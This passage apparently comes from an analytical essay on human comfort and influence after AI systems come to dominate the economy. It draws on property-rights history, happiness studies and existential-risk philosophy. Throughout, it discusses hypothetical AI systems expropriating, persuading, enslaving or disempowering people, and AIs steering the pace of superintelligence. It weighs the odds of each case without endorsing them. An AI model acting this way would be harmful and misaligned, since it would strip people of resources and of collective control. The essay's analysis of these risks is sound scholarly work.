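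Filan also worried that one violation of property rights could lead to others, since people trust those rights less once somebody has broken them. He imagined each AI system having a 0.5 percent chance of trying to expropriate people. If a hundred systems decided independently, there would be about a 39 percent chance that at least one would try. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AI systems might police one another to protect the arrangement they all relied on.

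Partial expropriation is harder to rule out. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American nations to take up modern farming, which he thought would let them live on much less land. He then wanted to pressure them into parting with most of the rest. Assadi guesses that they would have needed a tenth of their land. He considers this plan economically rational, though not just, and contrasts it with Andrew Jackson's expulsion of the Cherokee, which made other nations unwilling to trust American promises. If he is right, other groups' fear of being next keeps the powerful from taking everything but may not keep them from taking nine tenths.

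Assadi's closest example of a rational total expropriation is Tasmania, where nineteenth-century Europeans killed or removed a small population that had been isolated for about ten thousand years. He attributes this to the enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system. He therefore expects human property to be safest if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside existing economies and never coordinate perfectly. If one system overtook everyone else within days, it would have no other owners to reassure. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

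Kulveit notes that property lasts only while a state can and will enforce it. People might also be persuaded to give theirs away. He compares adults dealing with much more capable AI systems to five-year-olds dealing with adults, who can change what a child wants just by explaining things or showing the child something new. The law protects children from some of this influence, and adults might need similar protection, because property law does not help an owner who has been persuaded to sell.

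As the human share shrinks, AI systems may have less to gain from stealing it. In the two-rate calculation, seizing all human income would add about 7 percent to what AI systems direct in year 30, but only about 0.05 percent in year 60. This is less reassuring if people still own much of the Earth's land, which could be worth taking even when their income was not. Secure property also doesn't help people who own very little, such as the household in the earlier example, which loses its living space even though everyone's rights are respected.

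### Generosity and competition among AI systems

AI systems could make up for this by giving people even a small fixed fraction of their output. Suppose they gave 0.1 percent, less than rich countries have typically spent on foreign aid. In year 30, this would add only 2 units to the 163 that people already had. By year 60, it would add about 560 units, nearly twice people's own income of 295. A fixed fraction would also keep the human share from falling towards zero.

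People could stay comfortable even if few AIs were generous, because in a rich enough civilisation one system could support billions of people as a hobby. Some AIs might do so out of curiosity or respect for the species that created them, and others to show potential partners that they treat the weak decently. But if other systems wanted the land people lived on, the generous one would also need enough strength or allies to stop them.

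Competition could gradually eliminate generosity. Suppose two AI systems are identical except that one gives away 0.1 percent of its resources every year and the other reinvests everything. The generous one falls to half its rival's size after about 690 years. If it gives away 5 percent, this takes less than 14 years. Competition should therefore eliminate generosity more slowly when systems give away a smaller share of their resources, unless they are fighting for survival and even small advantages matter.

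AI systems might not compete this hard. They might agree on limits, since ruinous competition would defeat their purposes. They might copy their goals exactly, which would leave fewer variations for competition to select. The distances between stars might make territory easier to defend than to attack, which would give each system slack, meaning resources it could spend without falling behind. But exact copying would not help if some of the original systems gave people nothing, because those could still outgrow the rest. Yudkowsky adds that companies would replace an unambitious AI with a more profitable one, so selection against slack could begin before AI systems competed directly with one another.

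In the discussion of Nesov's essay, one participant pointed out that the heads of trillion-dollar companies are generally less ruthless than warlords, so the most selfish strategy does not always win. Another replied that this is because states and laws restrain selfishness. This suggests that AI systems' slack would protect people only if the systems had something like a government of their own, with laws that also covered people.

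### The danger in between

Nesov thinks most of the remaining danger comes before AI systems have an overwhelming advantage. Until then, protecting people takes considerable resources and is risky for the AI systems, because people can still fight back or build rival systems. The land and energy calculation is another reason to worry about this period, since the squeeze on people would be worst while AI systems did most of the spending but still drew on the same planet as everyone else.

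With the 0.1 percent gift, people in year 60 would account for about 0.15 percent of all spending. To have as much land and energy as they began with, they would need supply and efficiency together to improve about 600-fold. That is hard to imagine on Earth but would be easy with solar collectors in space, because the Earth intercepts only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Comfort would then depend on whether people could get by until the supply expanded, and on whether anyone gave them a share of it.

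Nesov describes one way the period could go well. The first AI systems to match humans might fear that a superintelligence would not share their values either, and use their influence to delay one until they knew how to build it safely. The delay would also make it more likely that the eventual superintelligence inherited whatever care for people the earlier systems had acquired in training. One commenter thought this unlikely because they saw no evidence that an AI would be as attached to its present values as many humans are to theirs.

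### When each side is right

Care and secure property can each exist without the other, and different people would be comfortable in each case.

| | Human property stays secure | Human property does not stay secure |
|---|---|---|
| **Some powerful AI systems care about people** | Owners live on their assets, and gifts can support everyone else | People stay comfortable if the systems that care can protect them from the others |
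| **None of them care** | People who own land or a growing stake in the AI economy can stay comfortable, while tenants and people on slowly growing payments lose out | People's comfort ends once taking their resources costs less than leaving them alone |

The pessimists are right if AI systems have no lasting care for people and soon stop needing to reassure one another about property. They are also right about most people if AI systems respect property but human ownership is very unequal, since people without assets depend on a state that may no longer need them. The optimists are right if AI systems care enough about people to bear the cost of supporting them both during the transition and afterward, and are strong enough to protect them from systems that don't care. The optimists could also be right even if no AI systems care about people, provided that AI develops gradually, AI systems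 continue to fear becoming obsolete, and nearly everyone owns land or a stake that grows with the economy.

In every case, people stay comfortable only if the supply of land and energy, or the efficiency with which they use it, grows at least as fast as their share of spending falls. This is easier to observe than the motives of AI systems. If rent, food and electricity became steadily harder to afford while almost everything else became cheaper, and AI-directed spending explained the difference, people would already be losing ground. Ordinary price statistics would show this years before most people went without necessities.

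## Whether comfortable people mind having no influence

If AI systems took over the economy and the state, people who kept their homes, incomes and doctors might not care who was in charge. Some writers accept that humanity could gradually lose its power, but argue that most individuals would hardly notice because they already have almost none.

### The argument that people are already powerless

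If an office worker in a rich democracy resigned, someone with similar skills would do her job. Her shopping has no visible effect on prices, and a recession could leave her unemployed for reasons she can neither influence nor understand. She can vote, but she may live in a district that one party always wins, and the politicians she helps to elect may break their promises. Recommendation algorithms choose much of what she watches. Nobody asked whether she wanted smartphones or social media, and she can do little about AI beyond declining to use it. Even her children's beliefs will probably end up closer to those of their own generation than to hers.

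Powerful people have little influence outside their own field. A prime minister can change taxes but can't do much about the birth rate, and a technology billionaire can't prevent a recession. Humanity as a whole does not seem to choose its direction either. Its values have changed enormously over the past thousand years, although no generation decided what they should become.

Most people are reasonably happy despite having little influence. They care about their families, friends, work and hobbies, and very few long to shape the future of the galaxy. On this view, an office worker should care little whether humans or AIs set her mortgage rate or design the algorithm that picks her films, since she has no influence over them in either case. With a share of the income from AI, she could also have better medicine and more free time. An AI-run government might even serve her better than the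 present one.

The claim that most people are happy has some support. Frey and Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, analysed interviews with more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland in 1992. On a scale from 1 to 10, residents rated their satisfaction with their lives at 8.2 on average, and fewer than 2 percent chose 1, 2 or 3. But Swiss citizens can vote directly on many laws, so these answers do not show how satisfied people would be without collective power.

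### What one voter gets from an electorate

The argument is largely accurate about individuals, but it has problems when it moves from what each person can do alone to what people can do together.

Suppose a government in a country with 10 million voters is considering a health reform that would cost each of 6 million patients 500 units of money a year. If one patient's vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the next election, her vote alone protects only 0.00005 units on average. But if the government drops the plan because it expects to lose the election over it, every patient keeps all 500 units, including those who have never voted.

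Customers benefit from one another in the same way. A bakery will not change its bread because one customer leaves, but it has to make bread that most of its customers like, so each of them gets better bread.

The office worker benefits from the power of other voters and customers because they share her needs, such as hospitals and edible food. Decisions that satisfy them therefore tend to suit her, even if she has never influenced one. If AI systems did most of the spending and governments no longer feared voters, she might not notice losing her own influence, which was already almost nothing. But she would also lose the protection she gets from everyone else's influence, which is worth far more to her.

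Political influence is often a weak protection. Voters keep bad governments in office, and large protests after the disputed 2020 election in Belarus did not remove Alexander Lukashenko. For most of history, most people could not vote. But rulers still needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so their experience is a poor guide to a world in which nobody needs people's work.

The observation that humanity as a whole does not choose its direction is harder to answer. If nobody chose the direction of technology and culture, there may be little collective control for AI to take away. Countries do sometimes choose together, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but most large changes are not planned this way.

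Even unplanned change, though, has so far depended on people's choices. A phone that nobody would buy does not spread, and neither does a religion that nobody would join. People can also learn to resist harmful inventions. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies have slowly become more aware of the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and addictive video games. They expect AI to produce subtler versions of these, such as propaganda bots that argue well and digital partners that people find enchanting, faster than people can learn to handle them. The office worker has never controlled her culture, but she has benefited from its changing slowly enough for people to notice what hurts them.

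The argument also relies on the small-scale influence that ordinary people have now. The office worker can't change the economy, but she can cheer up a colleague, teach her daughter to swim or organise a street party, and these activities supposedly keep her happy without power. But Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems replacing people as coworkers, advisors, therapists and romantic partners. If her colleagues were AI systems and her daughter preferred an AI swimming teacher, she would lose influence that she uses every day. She might be glad to give up some of these tasks, but her present happiness is no evidence that she would be content without the rest.

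### Heirs without power, and cultures without a majority

People who doubt that losing influence would matter, including Barnett, often point to the English aristocrats. Many of their descendants have trust funds and country houses, and live longer and more comfortably than their powerful ancestors did. Few would want their ancestors' power if it came with the risk of dying from smallpox.

The choice between power and modern medicine is artificial, because the vaccine that ended smallpox did not depend on aristocrats losing power. Isolating the effect of power would require comparing two people with the same modern medicine, only one of whom has any say in government. The British aristocratic families most often cited are also among the luckier ones. Many Russian aristocrats lost their property after the revolution of 1917, and some lost their lives.

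The surviving families also lost their power to other people. A duke's great-granddaughter has no county to rule, but she can vote, and the people around her want safe streets and working hospitals as much as she does. She still has a share of a collective power that has grown. The poor are also much better off than they were in the eighteenth century, but those gains came largely while they were acquiring votes and unions, though some see them as a sign that a rich society can be generous to people with no economic power. Neither case shows what happens to a group when power passes to something that does not need what the group needs.

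British aristocrats minded losing their power. In 1911, the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of parliament, gave up its veto over most laws only after the government threatened to create enough new lords to outvote the existing ones. Their descendants, who grew up without the veto, seem mostly not to miss it. If the same happened with AI, the generation that lost its influence might object strongly while its grandchildren were content. The results of a survey would then depend on when researchers carried it out.

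Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous cultures in North America to illustrate how a culture can flourish and lose influence at the same time. Modern tools have let artists make more elaborate traditional work, digital media have spread cultural knowledge more widely, and tribes have formed stronger ties with one another. In some ways these cultures are more vibrant than ever, but they are marginal within modern states. Human culture as a whole might end up in a similar position, with people making more and better art than ever while AI systems produce and consume most other culture.

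The comparison concerns how much a culture can express, not how well its members live or whether they accept their position. Many do not accept it. Inuit in northern Canada, for example, could make art without a territory of their own, but they also wanted a government, and they spent years negotiating the agreement that led to the creation in 1999 of Nunavut, where they are the majority.

The culture's vibrancy has also depended on people outside it. From 1885 to 1951, the Canadian government banned the potlatch, a ceremony of feasting and gift-giving that is central to many Indigenous societies on the Pacific coast. The ceremony could return openly once officials changed the law, but the people who valued it most could not change the law themselves. Someone who judged only by today's art would miss how much harm this lack of power did.

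Kulveit and colleagues say that a marginal but flourishing human culture would not be obviously bad in itself. They worry that people would have no way to correct it if it started to go wrong. A tenant with a good landlord may never think about housing law and be just as happy as one who knows it well. That knowledge matters only when the landlord tries to evict them. People may likewise not mind lacking influence while they don't need it, so their contentment is little evidence of how they would feel once they did.

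### Studies of personal control

Nobody can test directly whether comfortable people mind having no influence, because that would require comparing two equally comfortable societies, one of which had lost control over its future. Researchers have instead studied people who differ in how much control they have over their daily lives or how much say they have in local government.

Life in a nursing home is close to comfort without power, because staff feed and house the residents and make most of their decisions. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that having few decisions to make was part of the reason many residents were in poor condition. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they report an experiment in which one group of residents heard a talk saying they were responsible for themselves, got more freedom to make choices,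 and each looked after a plant. Another group heard that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff watered their plants.

The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* describes the experiment, which covered 45 residents of a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. Residents on the fourth floor heard the talk about responsibility, and those on the second floor were the comparison group. Staff rated the residents' happiness one week before the talks and three weeks after. The average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant. Fourth-floor residents also became more alert and active.

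Langer and Rodin's design makes it hard to be sure what caused their results. Hall objects in *Hotels and houseplants* that they assigned whole floors to each treatment instead of individual residents. One floor might have had more sunlight, kinder nurses or healthier residents, and with only one floor per treatment, no statistical test on the 45 residents can rule this out. McKnight's reports in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?* that the clinical psychologist James Coyne thinks changes in health-related behaviour could explain why residents do better with plants. Watering a plant, for example, involves standing up, bending and reaching.

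A follow-up study in 1977 reported that residents with more responsibility were less likely to have died eighteen months later. A correction the next year changed the z-score, which measures how far a result lies from what chance alone would be expected to produce, from 3.14 to 1.73. Researchers usually look for at least 1.96. If the treatment had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 600 attempts at the original score, but about once in 12 at the corrected one. The study therefore can't support the claim that people live longer when they have more control, though Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no effect on mortality, since weak evidence for an effect is not evidence against it.

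Even if the happiness result is right, it may support the view that people could be happy under AI rule. The residents gained choices over their own rooms and days, but no share in running the home, setting its budget or replacing its director. An AI system that provided for people could very easily give them this sort of control. It might let everyone plan their own day, keep a garden and choose their own doctor, while it decided everything that affected more than one household.

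The Whitehall II study, which has followed British civil servants since the 1980s, found that those with little control over their work were more likely to develop heart disease than colleagues with more control. Since all of them had office jobs, extreme poverty can't explain the difference. But the study was observational, and jobs with little control may differ in other ways that affect health. The study also measured personal control, such as deciding how to do a task or when to take a break. A senior official could have plenty of this control while carrying out policies that she had no part in choosing.

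### Direct democracy in Switzerland

Frey and Stutzer's survey comes closer to collective power. Switzerland's 26 cantons, or states, differ in how easily citizens can propose laws, block them or stop new public spending by popular vote. Frey and Stutzer scored each canton from 1 to 6, based on details such as how many signatures citizens need to force a vote and how long they have to collect them. They then compared people's satisfaction across cantons, allowing for income, age, education, family, employment and type of community.

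| Difference between otherwise similar people | Difference in the share who are "completely satisfied" with life |
|---|---|
| Living in a canton that scores one point higher for direct democracy | 2.8 percentage points higher |
| Living in Basel-Landschaft (score 5.69) instead of Geneva (1.75) | 11 points higher |
| Monthly income of over 5,000 francs instead of under 2,000, adjusted for household size | 6.8 points higher |
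| Being unemployed instead of employed | 21.1 points lower |

If Frey and Stutzer's estimates are taken at face value, moving from the canton with the fewest direct democratic rights to the one with the most raised satisfaction more than moving from the lowest income group to the highest. They suggest two reasons. Politicians whom citizens can overrule may make decisions closer to what citizens want, and people may also value taking part regardless of the result. A competent and kind AI government could make the decisions people want, but it could not give them the satisfaction of taking part.

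To separate the benefit of taking part in votes from the benefit of the results, Frey and Stutzer looked at foreigners living in Switzerland, who generally cannot vote but live with the results. An additional point on the index of direct democracy raised the share of completely satisfied people by 3.4 percentage points among citizens and 1.0 among foreigners. They conclude that about two thirds of the benefit comes from being able to take part. This is the most direct evidence here that comfortable people mind having no say, since citizens and foreigners in the same canton have the same roads, schools and hospitals.

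The evidence is fragile, however. When Frey and Stutzer directly tested the difference between citizens and foreigners, it was not statistically significant even by the loosest standard they used. Foreigners also differ from citizens in ways that could affect how much they care about local politics, such as how long they plan to stay.

Language is a larger problem, because people in the French-speaking cantons report lower satisfaction than people in the German-speaking ones and also have weaker direct democracy. The weaker rights could explain the lower satisfaction, but so could another difference between the regions, such as how people answer survey questions. Frey and Stutzer found that the link between direct democracy and satisfaction remained after they allowed for each canton's main language.

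In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008) reached the opposite conclusion using newer data from the Swiss Household Panel and more careful controls for language and religion. Once they allowed for language, they found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction, and people who shared a language were no happier where they had more direct democratic rights. This fits the view that the original result came mostly from cultural differences between regions. The question is not fully settled, but the 2000 study is now weak evidence on its own.

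People may value a say in government even if it doesn't make them happier. Swissinfo, in *Democracy gives more satisfaction even if not used*, reports some evidence that Swiss citizens with more direct rights are more satisfied with their democracy, and that having these rights matters more than using them. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2012), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, compared satisfaction with life and satisfaction with how democracy works across the 26 cantons, and questioned the assumption that one leads to the other. Someone can enjoy her life and still object to how others govern her, and a survey of life satisfaction would measure only her enjoyment.

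The range of influence in these data is also narrow. Geneva had the weakest direct democracy in Switzerland, but its citizens still elected a parliament and could launch some popular votes. Every canton relied on human workers, taxpayers and officials. Comparing Geneva with Basel-Landschaft therefore means comparing people who have some influence with people who have a little more. If powerlessness makes people unhappy only below a certain level of influence, nobody in the sample may have been near that level. The survey also covers a single year, and Swiss cantons began introducing direct votes in the mid-nineteenth century, so it does not follow anyone through the loss of a right they had grown up with.

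### Work, and learning not to mind

The largest number in the Swiss table, on unemployment, may be more relevant to an automated economy than the numbers on voting. Frey and Stutzer held income constant, so the 21-point gap does not come from having less money, and a generous basic income would not be enough to close it. But they also quote earlier research by the economist Andrew Oswald that found high happiness among retired people, who do not work either. Unemployed people may suffer because others expect them to have a job, or because they want one and can't get it. If nobody had to work, people might come to feel more like pensioners. Their first years without work could still be bad, since most adults would have built their lives around a job.

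Whether people adapted to having no influence would depend partly on what their culture taught them to want. Kulveit and colleagues note that many past societies would have found it wrong or incomprehensible to treat individual freedom as a main source of a good life, as the modern West does. People who grew up in a society that did not value a say in public affairs might not miss having one. But if AI systems wrote most of the stories, lessons and news, they would also influence whether children grew up wanting a say. People in such a society could be sincerely content, but we could not tell from their contentment how they would have felt if they had grown up wanting to govern themselves.

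## Whether a comfortable but powerless future wastes humanity's potential

People can be content and still be missing something enormous, so many writers on catastrophic risk compare a future with the best that humanity could have achieved, rather than judging it only by how its inhabitants feel. By this standard, a world of healthy, rich and satisfied people could be almost as bad as extinction. Whether it would be depends on what makes a future valuable, and these writers disagree about that.

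### Potential as the measure of catastrophe

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He calls sudden extinction a "bang". In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation changes "gradually but irrevocably" until the things people value have vanished or survive only to a tiny degree. This resembles a slow AI failure, although Bostrom was thinking of evolutionary competition over very long periods. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop much further. His example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly cheerful.

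*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes a category that fits comfort without power more closely, called flawed realization. Humanity reaches close to the highest possible level of technology, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Irremediably means that nobody can feasibly fix it, and dismally means that it allows only a small part of the value that was possible. A permanent loss of power is irremediable by definition, so the dispute is over whether it is dismal. Bostrom accepts that deciding this takes a value judgment, while deciding whether humanity is extinct does not.

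Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This can happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, or a dystopia they can never leave. The EA Forum's *Dystopia* entry explains that Ord divides such dystopias by who wants them. In an enforced dystopia, such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some of the inhabitants want it. In an undesired dystopia nobody does, and in a desired one most do. A slow AI failure could begin as an undesired dystopia if competition pushed every company and state towards an outcome that none of them had chosen. If later generations grew up liking the result, it would become a desired one. In Ord's scheme, their approval would change the kind of dystopia but would not show that the world was good.

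Kulveit and colleagues cite Ord when they argue that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell. The argument works if humanity's potential includes everything people could have done with the resources and freedom that AI systems would control. But Ord describes an inescapable dystopia as a world with "little or no value", which is an odd description of a rich and healthy population. It is plausible only if that population's life is compared with what was possible rather than with how people live today.

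### Nesov's levels, and how people confuse them

Nesov expects AI systems to care about people just enough to keep them comfortable. In *Levels of Doom*, he argues that debates about AI need to distinguish extinction, disempowerment and eutopia, his word for a good future. In a eutopia, biological humans have the resources and freedom to become as capable as any AI, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". They might think faster, keep backup copies of their minds or run several copies at once, but only if they chose to. Those who preferred to remain ordinary humans would also have reasonable resources.

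Under disempowerment, AI systems might forbid this growth or confine people to roles without real influence. Someone might live for ten thousand years in perfect health, learn every language and write admired symphonies, but never make a decision that mattered outside the human reserve.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov assumes that superintelligent systems will govern wherever humanity survives, even if people succeed completely in giving them good values. The two outcomes differ instead in how many resources people get, which limits their potential. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so a person with one star's worth could never match an AI with a galaxy's worth. After the stars have burned out, a small allotment would also limit how long people and their civilisations could last. Bostrom had made the related point that permanently preventing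 any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

Nesov thinks people often mistake disempowerment for one of the other outcomes. Someone who takes "doom" to mean extinction may believe that an argument against extinction answers the whole worry, when it may only show that people will survive without power. Many others already feel powerless and are doing fine, so disempowerment sounds much like a good future to them. The confusion also lets people defend a weaker claim than the one they care about. A person worried about extinction might defend a claim about existential risk, which is easier because it includes disempowerment. A person who welcomes superintelligence for its own sake might talk about the abundance it would bring. *Varieties of doom* describes this shifting between outcomes as a political tactic to make people seem to agree more than they do.

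Nesov concedes that not everyone will consider disempowerment undesirable, or avoidable even in a good future. He therefore thinks it sensible for campaigners against extinction to limit their argument to extinction. His distinctions clarify what people disagree about, but they do not show that disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction. Whether it is depends on how much value humanity loses along with the resources.

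### What four galaxies are worth

If AI systems left humanity a billionth of the 4 billion galaxies that Nesov counts as reachable, it would have 4 galaxies. A billionth of the galaxies in the observable universe would be several hundred, but the expansion of the universe has already put nearly all observable galaxies out of reach.

Four galaxies with 100 billion stars each contain 400 billion stars. If one star in a hundred supported ten billion people, 4 × 10¹⁹ people could be alive at once. Bostrom estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could ever live if humanity stayed on Earth, assuming a billion people at a time for a billion years. The four galaxies could hold 4,000 times that number at any one moment. Whether this outcome seems like a triumph or a loss of 99.9999999 percent depends on whether one expected humanity to stay on Earth or to settle everything in reach.

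How bad the loss is depends on how value grows with resources. A total utilitarian, who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, would treat value as roughly proportional to resources, because twice as many stars can support twice as many good lives. Someone else might think that each tenfold increase in stars adds the same amount of value, so that value grows with the logarithm of their number:

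value of 4 galaxies ÷ value of 4 billion galaxies = log₁₀(4 × 10¹¹) ÷ log₁₀(4 × 10²⁰) = 11.6 ÷ 20.6 ≈ 56%

A third person might think that a good life for some sizeable population is enough, and that more stars add almost nothing.

| What humanity ends up with | Value proportional to stars | Value grows with the logarithm of stars | A good life for some population is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 billion galaxies | 100% | 100% | 100% |
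| A thousandth (4 million galaxies) | 0.1% | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| A billionth (4 galaxies) | 0.0000001% | 56% | Nearly 100% |
| One star, the Sun | Almost nothing | 0% | Nearly 100% |

These results depend little on the estimated number of reachable star systems. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates roughly 10²², 25 times the figure above. With that estimate, the logarithmic result rises only to 59 percent, and the proportional result does not change.

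The 56 percent figure is unreliable for a different reason, which is that it assumes a single star is worth nothing. That would make a flourishing solar system no better than an empty one. Counting people instead of stars, at ten billion per star, raises the figure to 71 percent, and counting galaxies lowers it to 6 percent. A logarithmic view therefore supports the claim that 4 galaxies are worth far more than a billionth of the whole, but it doesn't support any particular percentage.

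In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill defines such percentages using gambles. A future is worth 56 percent of the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 56 percent chance of the best future and a 44 percent chance of extinction. If value is proportional to resources, a guarantee of 4 galaxies is worse than a gamble with a two-in-a-billion chance of getting everything and extinction otherwise. Most people would probably find this absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone can consider a gamble better in this sense and still think it wrong to take it on other people's behalf.

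Ordinary intuition fits much better with the view that a good life for some population is enough. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with no war and little suffering. Hardly anyone would give this up for a small chance of something better if the gamble carried a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction. The description leaves open who is in charge, so generous AI rulers could in principle provide all of it.

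But if extra value counts for less the more of it there already is, the worth of humanity's future depends on what exists elsewhere. Suppose humanity could reach 4 billion galaxies and other civilisations already fill a million times as many. Even all 4 billion would then be a tiny addition, and over so small a range any smooth curve of value is almost a straight line. Four galaxies would again be worth about a billionth as much as 4 billion. It seems strange that the importance of human power would depend on whether distant aliens exist. The paper takes this as a reason to doubt such views, and it also means they offer less reassurance about disempowerment than they seem to.

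### If only people who will exist anyway matter

Both the proportional and the logarithmic view count it as a loss if people who could have existed are never born. Many people reject this because they think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, it is no loss if a trillion possible people never come into existence, because nobody is deprived of anything.

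On this view, 4 galaxies look like plenty. Shared among the 8 billion people now alive, they would give each person 50 stars. If AI systems also cured ageing, the people alive today would be among those who benefit most.

Bostrom argues that even a person-affecting view should care about humanity's long-run share of resources. If people could live on as software or repair their bodies indefinitely, the amount of life open to each would be proportional to the resources they controlled. With all 4 billion galaxies, each person now alive would have 50 billion stars instead of 50, and could in principle have a billion times as much life. This argument is sound for anyone who wants as much life as possible, but it doesn't apply to people who would be satisfied with a million good years.

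A commenter on *Levels of Doom* recalls a poll about a harder case, in which everyone now alive lives happily and dies of old age, but no more children are born. On a strict person-affecting view, little is wrong with this apart from the disappointment of people who wanted children or hoped humanity would continue. Anyone who finds it terrible must think something matters besides the welfare of people who will exist anyway. That could be the people who might have been born, or it could be the future of humanity as a shared project, an idea Bostrom quotes from the philosopher Robert Adams. For Adams, this project includes the search for knowledge, the development of the arts and the hope for a more just society. A comfortable humanity could still make music and argue, but if AI systems made every important discovery and settled every question of justice, people would be spectators of much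 of the project.

A person-affecting view also changes how long humanity should be willing to wait. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if we judge outcomes mainly by what is desirable for people now alive, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years from now would be a major existential catastrophe, because almost all of them would have died by then. Nesov prefers a longer delay, suggesting that humanity could wait perhaps a thousand years before building superintelligence and then keep far more than a sliver. If one galaxy moves out of reach every three years, the delay would put about 330 galaxies out of reach, less than a ten-millionth of the total. On a view that counts future people, avoiding disempowerment is easily worth that loss, but someone now aged forty would probably die because of the delay.

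In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov doubts that people really hold this view, because so few sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope that later technology can restore them. This is weak evidence, because people can care a great deal about living longer and still doubt that cryonics would work. One commenter declined to sign up because they doubted that a restored brain would still be them and that the freezers would keep running through a period of upheaval.

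### If AI systems create value too

The table counts only the galaxies that humanity keeps, which would be correct only if nothing worthwhile happened in the other 3,999,999,996.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species, because he sees no reason to think that biological categories match what people have reason to value. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes a similar remark by Ord, who says that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude the value of the environment, other animals or humanity's successors. On these views, a galaxy full of AI systems with rich and happy lives could fulfil humanity's potential, even if no human had any say in it. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the related point that if AI systems replaced humans entirely, the human species would be extinct, but the civilisation that humans started would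 not be.

If value is proportional to resources, small differences in what AI systems value matter far more than the size of humanity's share. Suppose AI systems got only 1 percent as much value out of each galaxy as humans would. Their 4 billion galaxies would still be worth as much as 40 million run by humans, ten million times humanity's 4. The assumption of proportional value makes keeping only 4 galaxies look like a disaster, but it also makes those 4 nearly irrelevant to the total.

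The AI part could also be worth nothing. Bostrom's example is an immensely capable civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience. It might have factories and research stations around every star and nobody to enjoy them. The AI part could instead be worse than nothing, if it contained great numbers of suffering minds. This possibility troubles even people who think a good life for some population is enough. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that although there may be a limit to how good a future can get, there seems to be no limit to how bad, since ten times as much suffering seems about ten times as bad. If so, a happy human reserve could not make up for the rest.

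MacAskill mentions that a society run by AI systems could reach a nearly ideal future if those systems discovered what is truly valuable and pursued it. But *Beyond Existential Risk* considers an immortal dictator who might learn what is morally right and not care, or might avoid finding out to keep their present aims. AI systems with strange goals could do the same.

Nesov draws the boundary more narrowly than Bostrom. His "future of humanity" excludes alien AI systems unless people, thinking carefully from within that future, would endorse them as a good part of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the related view that human values are distinctive. On that view, a democracy that gave votes to fast-multiplying digital minds might lose almost everything worthwhile, even if it broke no laws and harmed nobody.

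How much people should mind being replaced depends on which of these boundaries is right, and no experiment can settle that. Some parts of the question are easier to investigate, such as whether AI systems could be conscious and what goals they will have. Someone who accepted Bostrom's broad definition and became convinced that future AI systems would lead good lives would have much less reason to call human disempowerment a catastrophe.

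### Futures between catastrophe and success

Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is that people acting for the good of humanity should generally aim to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule works best if almost all futures are either very good or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this is probably false.

The paper accepts that some comfortable futures would be worthless, such as one in which an AI took over, created almost nothing of value and conserved humans "as we have done with giant pandas". It counts that as an existential catastrophe. But it objects to also classing as worthless the wide range of futures in which humans and various AI systems, or different groups of humans, each control part of what exists.

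It illustrates the problem with ignoring that range through a choice about world government. Suppose such a government would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction, but would be authoritarian enough to make the whole future 5 percent less valuable. Relative to a future with certain survival and no such government, the expected value is 99 percent without the government and 95 percent with it. Following maxipok would mean choosing the government because it removes the extinction risk, even though its expected value is lower.

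Humanity's share of power could vary in the same continuous way. The paper suggests that groups may divide up space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins, and that the division could last indefinitely because a star system is probably easier to defend than to attack. If the reachable galaxies were divided according to the shrinking human share in the calculation with two growth rates, people would get about 2.6 billion of them with settlement beginning in year 10, 1 billion in year 20 and 250 million in year 30. There is no particular year when the outcome changes from success to catastrophe. If value is proportional to resources and only the human part counts, starting in year 30 instead of year 20 loses about a fifth of everything humanity could have had. On the logarithmic view, it loses about 3 percent.

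Humanity could keep power and still fall far short of its potential. MacAskill counts both extinction and permanent disempowerment as near-total losses of value, but he thinks that even if humanity avoids them, it will probably achieve less than a tenth of what it could. In his illustration, humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future that follows is worth 10 percent of the best possible one. Removing all the risk would add 2 percent of the best future's value, because it makes a 10 percent future 20 percentage points more likely. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the surviving futures ideal would add 72 percent, or 36 times as much, though he expects this to be harder.

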